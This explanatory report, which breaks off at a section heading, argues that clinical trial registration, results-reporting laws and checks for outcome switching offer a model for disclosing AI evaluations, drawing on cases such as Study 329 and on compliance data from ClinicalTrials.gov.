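# Clinical trial registration and reporting rules as a model for disclosing AI evaluations

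## What do drug trials and AI evaluations have in common?

Clinical trial registration means entering a medical study in a public database before it begins. Medicine adopted registration, along with rules on what trial reports must contain, because drug companies and researchers had published favourable trials and withheld others. Some AI researchers now want comparable rules for evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. AI developers run many of these tests on their own models and decide which results to publish.

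### Randomised trials

In a clinical trial, investigators assign people to a treatment and measure what follows. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) definition, reproduced in the University of Illinois' *Clinical Trial (NIH definition)*, covers effects on behaviour as well as on the body. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new drug and who gets a comparison, such as an older drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). This makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, so a large difference in their outcomes suggests that the drug caused it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, regard well-run randomised trials as the most reliable evidence on the benefits of a treatment.

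The investigators first write a protocol, which sets the trial's methods. Hopewell and colleagues want the trial's steering committee to sign the protocol before any participant joins a trial group, and the full statistical plan before the dataset closes. Either document may change later for a good reason, such as new evidence, as long as each version records what changed, when and why.

The protocol names the primary outcome, the one measure by which readers should judge the trial. Many trial documents call it the "primary endpoint", which the MRCT Center's *Clinical Research Glossary* explains as the measure that answers the main research question. For a blood-pressure drug, the investigators must choose the variable (systolic or diastolic pressure), the metric (change from the start, or final value), the summary (a mean, or the share of patients below some level) and the time point. Two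 options for each of the first three and three options for the time point give 24 different outcomes from the same patients. A trial may also measure secondary outcomes, but according to *Study outcome measurement*, guidance from the NIH centre NCATS, these cannot replace the primary outcome when a company seeks approval to sell the drug.

A trial has a null result when the groups differ on the primary outcome by no more than chance could easily produce. By convention, investigators treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and its maker checks 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one passes this test is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The true figure would usually be lower because outcomes measured in the same patients tend to be correlated. But a paper that reports only the outcome that passed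 will look much like a paper about a drug that works.

### AI evaluations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. Some are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people search for ways to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have, for example, only an internet search. These studies often randomise their participants (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*), so a few AI evaluations are already randomised trials in the medical sense.

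The result of an evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task on one attempt with a bare question may complete it with web search, a better prompt and fifty attempts. Perhaps the closest equivalent in a drug trial is the dose, since a trial at a tenth of the usual dose would show few side effects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, lists proper elicitation, along with controls and baselines, among the elements of a test that need careful attention.

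Some evaluation results have consequences that the developer announced beforehand. A risk threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR reviewed twelve published safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting deployment in nine. A high score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, for example, can therefore delay a product.

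Developers present their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which they usually release with the model. McCaslin and colleagues observe that companies cite these results to support important claims about how risky a model is. The reports do not follow a common plan. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found them hard to compare because laboratories test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

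### The shared problem

In both fields, the organisation that runs the tests often has a stake in the outcome and also chooses what to publish. In a survey of 200 fully industry-funded drug trials, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, the funder had helped design 87% of them. AI developers are even more closely involved in their own evaluations, since the staff who run a test may work for the company that is about to sell the model.

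In medicine, publication bias is the greater chance that a study with a favourable result is published. Selective reporting happens within a study, when researchers publish some measurements or analyses and omit others because of their results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, describes similar practices in AI. A developer could report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, compare the model with rivals only where it looks better, or choose the metric after seeing the results. The paper also examines recent system cards from some of the largest developers and finds very little information on why they chose the tests they reported, or whether they ran others and left them out.

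A reader who sees eight good results in such a report can't tell whether the developer ran eight tests or thirty. Eight successes in eight tests would be strong evidence, but the best eight results from thirty tests would be much weaker, for the same reason that one lucky outcome in 20 proves little about a drug.

Drug trials and AI evaluations differ, however, in which results count as favourable. A drug maker hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer hopes for a high score on a coding benchmark but a low one on a weapons test. Low scores are easy to get, because poor elicitation produces them. People outside the companies have biases too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, points out that academics have reason to publish attacks that succeed and forget those that fail, while developers may stress the defences they tested and omit attacks they never ran.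 It concludes that neither body of work is an unbiased census.

### Medicine's four remedies

Readers can check that a trial exists by searching a registry, a public, time-stamped database in which investigators enter a trial before the first participant joins. Each trial receives an identifying number that later papers quote. Before registries, an unpublished trial could leave no public trace. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before the first participant joined. Anyone can now search a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of the blood-pressure drug, look for papers bearing their numbers, and see which trials finished years ago with no paper and no posted results.

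Reporting guidelines address published papers that omit information readers need. The best known is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that dates from 1996 and now has 30 items. One item covers how many people were assigned to each group, how many received the treatment and how many were included in the analysis, with reasons for the losses. A reader who sees that 200 people joined but only 150 appear in the results can then ask about the other 50. CONSORT tests only whether a report is complete. Hopewell and colleagues state that it is not meant for grading a trial's quality, and it does not prescribe correct methods.

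A reader who has both the registered plan and the paper can also check whether the outcomes changed. Perhaps the plan for the blood-pressure drug named the mean change in systolic pressure at twelve weeks, but the paper leads with the share of patients below a target at six weeks. This is outcome switching if the authors don't mention the change. A change that they declare and explain, as CONSORT asks, is a disclosed deviation and may be quite proper. Readers can make this comparison only if the plan is specific, and Hopewell and colleagues warn that registry entries are often very ambiguous about key points. If a plan names only "blood pressure", readers can't tell whether the measure or the time point changed.

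These three checks all rely on what the company or the investigators choose to write down, but the fourth uses an independent review of the evidence. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own physicians and statisticians analyse the data and write up their conclusions. The FDA publishes these reviews for new drugs that it approves. Readers can compare a review with the journal articles to see whether reviewers who had the data and no stake in the drug's sales agreed with the company. They sometimes also learn of trials that were never published in a journal.

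### Who draws the comparison

Carro and colleagues make the most direct argument from incentives, likening the pressure on AI developers to report positive results to the pressure on drug developers to show that their drugs work. They write that this pressure led companies and researchers in medicine to hide or play down evidence that drugs were ineffective or had side effects, and they expect something similar in AI if nothing checks it. They use medicine more to explain the problem than to design their solution. Their preregistration step follows practice across several sciences, including psychology, and their sequence of stages follows CRISP-DM, a data-mining standard from the 1990s.

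McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. CONSORT, from medicine, is one of their examples of a reporting standard that benefited its field, and the drug Vioxx is one of their warnings. By their account, its maker, Merck, purposely obscured worrying data about the drug for five years before it left the market, exposing many patients to substantial cardiovascular risk. Vioxx is arguably the closer precedent for AI because it concerns concealed harm, which dangerous-capability tests are also meant to find. McCaslin and colleagues caution that not all lessons from other fields will translate to AI evaluation.

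*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, lists the institutions of the two industries side by side. It marks the AI counterparts of public trial databases, independent auditors and safety committees as "Not a standard".

Other proposals recommend similar measures without drawing on medicine. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers register attack and defence protocols before running them and preserve null results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) urges developers to publicly preregister an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, without necessarily committing to fixed thresholds. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a verifiable, time-stamped plan made before the test itself is built, regardless of which models later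 take it.

### Two claims of different strength

Supporters of registration claim, at a minimum, that it reveals omissions. If a developer registers twelve evaluations and its model report covers nine, anyone can identify the three that are missing without judging whether the twelve were good tests. This works only if the developer registers before running anything. A time stamp proves that a plan is older than the report, but a company could still run its tests privately, see the scores and then register. Carro and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that outside feedback on the plan, with changes required before testing starts, would discourage it.

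Registration may improve evaluations, but it doesn't guarantee that they are sound. Carro and colleagues argue that a team that has to write out its analysis beforehand may notice that it will have too few data points, and McCaslin and colleagues think that deciding what a score will mean before the run promotes impartiality. A developer can still register a weak test, run it exactly as planned, report every number and learn little.

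The physician's essay offers a way to see how little failed attempts to elicit a capability prove. Suppose *n* independent teams try to elicit a dangerous capability from a model and all fail. If each team has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one such team in a thousand would succeed. After ten, the true success rate could still be about one in four. Registration does not change this calculation, and the essay says that teams of three to ten experts typically do the assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

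Several of the proposals distinguish disclosure from soundness. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a model report could fully meet their standard even if its evaluations were highly flawed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a study with a sound causal design still falls short on transparency if it omits preregistration and disclosure.

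Ajeya Cotra's objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) goes further. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. This objection seriously weakens the stronger claim. The modest claim survives, because outsiders can count missing tests without agreeing on what the tests mean. However, a reader who cannot interpret the nine published results will learn little from hearing that three more went unpublished.

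## Does registering trials make missing results visible?

Researchers have long known that journals publish too few unfavourable results. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) traces the evidence back to surveys of journal articles that began in 1959 and found improbably high proportions of statistically significant results. Later surveys of authors and peer reviewers showed that people were less likely to submit "negative" studies or recommend them for publication. These surveys were good evidence of bias, but a doctor couldn't use them to find out which trials of a particular drug were missing, because that requires a list of trials compiled before their results are known.

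### How registration came about

In *Publication bias*, Simes (1986) used an international register in which some investigators had entered their cancer trials. He examined trials comparing combination chemotherapy with a single drug for advanced ovarian cancer. Patients on the combination lived longer in the published trials, but the difference was not statistically significant in the registered trials, which included unpublished ones. The registered trials were the better sample because their inclusion didn't depend on their results. Simes proposed an international registry of all clinical trials.

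*Registering clinical trials*, a 1999 article in the *BMJ*, used the heart drug lorcainide to illustrate the danger of leaving trials unreported. Data from one trial suggested that the drug increased deaths among people who had had a heart attack, but the trial went unreported for over a decade. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing drugs of the same class, which the article said shortened up to 70,000 lives a year in the United States. Publishing this trial might not have changed their minds, but a register would at least have let other researchers ask what had happened to it.

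The FDA Modernization Act of 1997, the first US law on trial registration, led to the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The act required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Most medical journals still published unregistered trials. An editor who insisted on registration risked losing good papers to a rival journal that did not.

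The issue drew more attention in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents, published one of them and held back unfavourable findings from the rest. The company denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

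The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced its registration rule the following month. According to the medical news site HCPLive, the committee then consisted of 11 major journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. They accepted any registry that gave the public free access and had a way to validate its data, though at the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified. Because the journals acted together, researchers could not easily avoid the rule by submitting to a competing journal.

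The rule was effective in large part because investigators had to register while they still hoped for a result worth publishing in a leading journal. If the trial then disappointed them, they could abandon the paper, but the registry entry remained. AI developers publish their own model reports without needing a journal's approval, so a similar rule for them would need another way to pressure them to comply.

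But the editors could not make anyone report a disappointing trial. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added that duty by requiring sponsors of certain trials of drugs, devices and other FDA-regulated products to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year, whether or not a journal publishes them. A sponsor is the company, university or person that starts and controls a trial. Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety, are exempt from reporting results.

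For years sponsors and regulators disagreed about which trials the law covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes how this confusion also undermined outside attempts to measure compliance. The government resolved most of the confusion with a regulation called the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, a decade after the act. The rule defined covered trials by criteria that correspond to fields in the registry, so outsiders could work out, for most trials, whether results had to be reported. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

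### Reading a registry entry

Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure drug registers its trial. The main fields of the entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | "NCT" and eight digits |
| First submitted | 1 March 2022 |
| Study start | 15 March 2022 |
| Primary outcome | Mean change in systolic pressure from the start of treatment |
| Time frame | 12 weeks |
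| Primary completion date | 10 June 2024 |
| Results | None posted |

A trial's registration number connects its registry entry to any papers about the trial. If authors include the number in an abstract, software can match the paper to the entry, and ClinicalTrials.gov adds many of these links automatically. Authors sometimes omit or mistype the number, so a reader who finds no linked paper still has to search by drug, investigator and title.

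Readers can tell whether the company registered in time by comparing the entry date with the start date. Here, the company registered two weeks before the start. An entry dated June 2024 would have been far less useful, because by then the company could have seen the data and chosen its primary outcome to fit the data.

Registering the outcome and its time frame commits the company to one of the many possible measures of blood pressure. The company may edit the entry later, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates. If the time frame changed from twelve weeks to six in May 2024, anyone could see the change in the entry's history and ask why the company made it a month before the trial ended.

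The deadline for reporting results is counted from the primary completion date, which DeVito and colleagues define as the date of the last participant's final follow-up visit for the primary outcome. For this trial, the results were due by 10 June 2025. A company can obtain a certificate of delay, for instance if the FDA has not yet approved the drug for sale. Without one, if the results section is still empty after that date, anyone reading the registry entry can see that the results are missing and who the sponsor is.

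The FDA wrote to the drug company Duchesnay about a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The agency said the company appeared not to have submitted results to the registry, and asked it to check its records and promptly submit anything required. Without the registry entry, an outsider would have had little reason to suspect that a trial in this group existed.

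Missing results in a registry entry do not show what the trial found, or even that the results are secret. In 2021 the FDA sent Accuitis a notice over a trial of a rosacea treatment with 36 planned participants. The registry had no results, but the entry already linked to a publication from June of that year, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*.

### Heart trials before and after registration

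Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, produced the most striking numbers in favour of registration. They studied every large trial funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012 that tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year. Of the 55 trials, all 25 published in 2000 or later were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the 30 earlier ones were.

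Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier investigators were freer to measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. They could find no stated primary outcome in 7 of the 30 earlier papers, while all 25 later papers named one. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the later trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the twelve included the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to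 the success rate before 2000.

Other changes around 2000 might also explain the decline, and Kaplan and Irvin tested several of these explanations and found some unconvincing. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Industry involvement doesn't explain the decline either, because companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running its trials, and CONSORT had raised expectations of trial reports in the same years. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

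The paper's tables give further reason for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing a heart attack or a death. Only 4 of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of that kind, and one of those four was among the two later trials that succeeded. So the later trials were, on the whole, testing for effects that are harder to achieve.

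The other reason is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, a much weaker test than registration before the first participant joins. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, and two of them published their main results that year. Some of these investigators may have fixed their primary outcome years earlier in a protocol, but registration can't have committed them to it from the start.

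The before-and-after comparison therefore suggests that declaring outcomes in advance reduces false successes, but it is only weak evidence that the registry caused the reduction. Kaplan and Irvin chose large NHLBI trials because investigators publish nearly all of them, so the comparison is also only indirect evidence about missing trials. Comparing registered plans with published outcomes trial by trial makes it easier to judge whether they match.

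### How many results arrive

The direct evidence on missing trials comes from counting overdue entries. DeVito and colleagues downloaded all of ClinicalTrials.gov in September 2019 and wrote software to apply the Final Rule's criteria to each of its 316,342 entries. They excluded 294,817 that fell outside the rule, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 with certificates of delay, which left 4,209 trials whose results were due.

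Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%). Including late submissions, they had reported results for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 with nothing posted. The share reported on time had been flat since July 2018. Earlier studies found lower rates, but they included trials that the law did not cover, so the difference doesn't measure how much the Final Rule helped.

The deadline had some effect. Submissions rose steeply as it approached, and the median trial reported after 424 days, about two months late. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of the other sponsors, which are mostly universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were also far more reliable than those with few.

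This pattern suggests that much of the evidence is missing because nobody had the job of submitting it. The campaign group TranspariMED similarly thinks that at universities, deliberate concealment is less of a problem than the lack of any career reward for writing up a treatment that failed. But DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it.

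In an April 2026 news release, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry, compared with 36% in the 2019 count. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) also cites a figure of 21.5% from a widely used independent tracker. The three figures use somewhat different definitions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but even the lowest means that about one in five covered trials lacks the results that the law requires in the registry.

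TranspariMED blames the eight-percentage-point gap between the regulator's figure and an outside tracker's on the drafting of the law, which forces FDA staff to search a trial's files to establish whether it is covered. Some of the deciding facts are not public. For example, ClinicalTrials.gov does not disclose whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug, because that is commercially confidential, so DeVito and colleagues left out trials whose status depended on it. Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI developers would want outsiders to be able to tell from public information which evaluations it covers.

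Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries. DeVito and colleagues explain that a sponsor whose entry wrongly makes a trial look overdue is still in breach. A company therefore can't excuse missing results by saying it filled in the form carelessly.

### Penalties on paper

The Final Rule allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record that the FDA had fined anyone or taken any other public enforcement action under the rule. An FDA analyst told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and would concentrate on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

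The FDA first sends the sponsor a letter, called a pre-notice, about a possible violation and asks the sponsor to correct it. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA may investigate further and issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which it publishes. The sponsor then has 30 days to comply before it risks a fine.

Few pre-notices lead to formal notices. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices, all since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists no fines for the eight recipients. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to start imposing fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency granted the group's request to begin publishing pre-notices.

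On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. The agency later told the magazine *Undark*, in a statement that TranspariMED quotes, that this was its first broad email campaign on the subject and that automated messages made better use of its resources than case-by-case review. The messages asked sponsors to check their own obligations, so the FDA did not have to settle each trial's legal status first.

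Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, expects hundreds of results to appear and says similar nudges from European regulators have worked well. TranspariMED had recommended this approach, so his optimism should be discounted somewhat. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to go straight to fines. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and count how many of the missing results they post, which would be a fair test of who is right.

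The FDA followed up with individual letters. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the most recent went to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The letter to Duchesnay about the Diclegis trial contains the phrase "potential noncompliance", the agency's wording for a pre-notice, whereas a formal notice would state that a violation had occurred. These letters are therefore probably pre-notices. TranspariMED's page, updated in November 2026, still lists eight formal notices and no fines.

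A formal notice can work quickly even without a fine. The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, after the company had failed to answer an earlier letter. According to RAPS, Acceleron filed the results within a day of receiving the notice, and they were negative. One case is little evidence about the other thousand or more, but it shows that a company can withhold an unfavourable result it could have posted almost at once.

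Outsiders have meanwhile created public pressure to report results. DeVito and colleagues turned their software into a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors and keeps a running total of the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute still updates it, most recently in November 2026. Without the registry, people could suspect that results were missing, but a small university team could not maintain a list of the overdue trials.

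### When registration is optional

Observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happens to patients without assigning a treatment, are exempt from the results deadline and usually from the journals' rule. Some researchers register them anyway. In *Planned but ever published?*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2024) followed up registered studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Many of the newer models use machine learning, so these studies are among the closest things in a medical registry to an AI evaluation.

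White, at Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues searched almost 90,000 ClinicalTrials.gov entries for observational studies registered between 2000 and March 2022. They found 928 for studies intended to develop a prediction model or test an existing one. They then looked for papers from these studies by searching for the entries' identifiers, checking papers the investigators had listed, and using software that matches entries to articles.

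Only 137 of the 928 registered studies had a matching paper, but about half of the studies dated from 2020 or later, so the raw count exaggerates the problem. After allowing for the time each study had had, White and colleagues estimated that 2.8% had a paper within two years of starting, 12.3% within five years and about 27% within ten.

That is much worse than the record for trials under the 2007 law, but White and colleagues counted peer-reviewed papers, whereas DeVito and colleagues counted results posted in the registry, which don't need an editor's approval. Prediction studies also tend to have less money than trials, and some surely stopped for lack of data. Others may have produced a model that performed too poorly to interest a journal. The entries seldom give the reason, and 15% of them had the status "unknown", which the registry applies when investigators stop updating an unfinished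 study.

Optional registration also left many entries late or vague. Investigators registered 74 studies (7.9%) after completing them, so readers cannot tell from those entries whether the plan came before the results. About a third of the entries for new models mentioned validation (a check of how well the model predicts), but fewer than half of those specified a method. A researcher who left the method open could try several checks and report the most flattering result. Investigators also registered many of the older heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample late, adding them to ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results.

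A reader can detect a late entry from its dates and a vague one from its wording, but a study that nobody registered has no entry to check. White and colleagues note that their estimate may be too favourable, because researchers who volunteer to register are perhaps more likely than others to publish. They could give no figure for studies that were never registered.

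## What did comparing registered plans with published papers reveal?

Even when a trial has a timely registry entry and a published paper, the two may describe different outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 literature review, lists the usual forms of outcome switching. Investigators may drop a registered primary outcome, demote it to a secondary one, change when they measure it, promote a secondary outcome in its place or add a new one.

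Switching outcomes misleads readers because it hides how many chances a drug had to succeed. If a company tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A company that can choose which outcome to report after seeing the results is therefore about eight times as likely to claim a false success as one that must report a single outcome it named beforehand.

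Readers can correct for the testing of ten outcomes only if they know about all ten. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by ten, so each outcome has to meet a 0.5% threshold. The chance of at least one false success then falls back to about 4.9%.

### Study 329

One of the best-documented cases is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began it in 1994 at centres in the United States and Canada. The patients took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol specified two primary outcomes, both measured on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), where higher scores mean worse depression. They were the change in total score and the share of patients who "responded", meaning that they finished with a score of 8 or less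 or at least halved their starting score.

Keller, Ryan and colleagues concluded in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (2001) that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. Keller's university announced the result under the headline *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001).

The protocol was not public. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, could compare it with the paper only because a law firm suing GSK had obtained about 10,000 pages of company documents and won the release of some of them. Their comparison gives these p values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing):

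| Outcome | Status in the protocol | p value, paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total HAM-D score | Primary | 0.13 |
| Response (HAM-D of 8 or less, or score at least halved) | Primary | 0.11 |
| Depression subscale of a diagnostic interview | Secondary | 0.07 |
| Clinician's rating of improvement, mean | Secondary | 0.09 |
| Everyday independence, rated by a parent | Secondary | 0.15 |
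| Self-esteem | Secondary | 0.54 |
| Health and quality of life | Secondary | 0.46 |
| Relapse during the follow-on phase | Secondary | 0.24 |
| HAM-D of 8 or less | Absent | 0.02 |
| Depressed-mood item of the HAM-D | Absent | 0.001 |
| Depressed-mood item of the interview | Absent | 0.05 |
| Clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | Absent | 0.02 |

Paroxetine failed on all eight outcomes in the protocol and succeeded only on four that weren't in it. Keller and colleagues disclosed some of these failures. They named both primary outcomes in their abstract, reported that the drugs made no difference on the parents' and patients' own ratings, and printed the p values for both primary outcomes in their main results table. But in the text they wrote that paroxetine had beaten placebo on "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)", then gave the percentages for a different measure,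 a final score of 8 or less, which 63.3% of the paroxetine group and 46% of the placebo group reached. On response as the protocol defined it, the figures were 66.7% and 55.2%, and the difference was not significant.

Keller and colleagues also wrote that they had declared the extra depression measures "a priori", or in advance. Jureidini and colleagues found support for this claim for two of the four measures, which appear in company documents from April 1997, six months before the company unblinded the trial (revealed which patients had taken which drug). But the depressed-mood items appear in no document from before the unblinding, and the earliest mention of the interview item came at least eight months after it.

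By their count, the company tested at least 27 outcomes, of which these four succeeded. Four independent successes might favour the drug a little, since chance alone would produce one or two among 27 independent outcomes. These four are much weaker evidence because they overlap heavily, and a patient whose mood happened to lift would score better on all of them.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2015) reanalysed the original data by following the protocol. The protocol required a test of all three groups together first, and a comparison of each drug with placebo only if that test was significant. Keller and colleagues had reported only the separate comparisons. Le Noury and colleagues ran the overall test on the protocol's outcomes and found no significant effect. Total HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6. The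 protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the analysis plan that supposedly listed the four added outcomes, but never received it.

The harms were more serious than the paper's conclusion suggested. Keller and colleagues recorded suicidal thoughts and gestures under "emotional lability". They reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on placebo, but said the treating investigators attributed only one of the 11, a headache, to the drug. Jureidini and colleagues reviewed the case narratives in the company's report and counted at least eight adolescents on paroxetine who had harmed themselves or developed suicidal thoughts, compared with one on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was ineffective and unsafe in this trial.

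The critics had competing interests too. Jureidini co-wrote both critical papers, and Le Noury and colleagues declared interests that included payments to him from the law firm and another co-author's work as an expert witness against GSK. The company replied that the 2001 article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not false or misleading. None of this affects the main finding about efficacy, because Keller and colleagues' own table shows the failure on both primary outcomes. A *JAMA* reviewer had noticed the overlap between the two definitions in 1999, when the journal rejected an earlier draft.

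Few prescribers could have known any of this. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the FDA criticised the study in 2002, the same year US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. In 2012 GSK was fined $3 billion, partly for fraudulently promoting the drug.

### From ethics files to public registries

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, published in *JAMA* in 2004 by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examined how often investigators depart from their plans, which a lawsuit that reveals one trial's plan can't show. The study used the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had approved 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995. Investigators had published 102 of these trials by 2003, and Chan and colleagues compared their protocols, with any amendments, with all 122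 resulting articles.

At least one primary outcome had changed in 51 of the 82 trials that named one (62%). None of those trials' articles mentioned a protocol amendment. The changes favoured statistically significant outcomes in 16 trials, non-significant outcomes in 14, and a mix of the two in 11. Chan and colleagues couldn't tell which way the changes went in the other 10. Some changes may have had good reasons, such as a measurement that proved impossible to make.

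The evidence of bias was clearer in how fully the articles reported each outcome. The odds that an article gave enough detail for other researchers to use a result were 2.4 times as high for significant benefits as for non-significant ones. For example, if articles fully reported 50% of the non-significant outcomes, they would fully report 71% of the significant ones. For harms the ratio was 4.7, but only 18 trials had usable data, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.

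Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, but the protocol or the article showed that all 42 had. Asking researchers about missing results is evidently less reliable than reading their plans. Chan and colleagues recommended registering trials and publishing protocols, a few months before the leading journals announced their registration rule.

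By 2009, researchers could make a similar comparison without access to confidential files. Mathieu and colleagues, also writing in *JAMA*, examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading journals had published in 2008. They found no registration for 89, and most of the others they excluded had been registered late or without a clear primary outcome. That left 147 trials that had been registered before they ended, with a clear primary outcome.

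The published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of these 147 trials (31%). Mathieu and colleagues could work out the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. This is stronger evidence of bias than the even split in the Danish trials, though it comes from only 23 papers. Mathieu and colleagues had already excluded the trials with the worst registration, so the drop from 62% to 31% doesn't show that registration halved the problem.

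### COMPare writes to the journals

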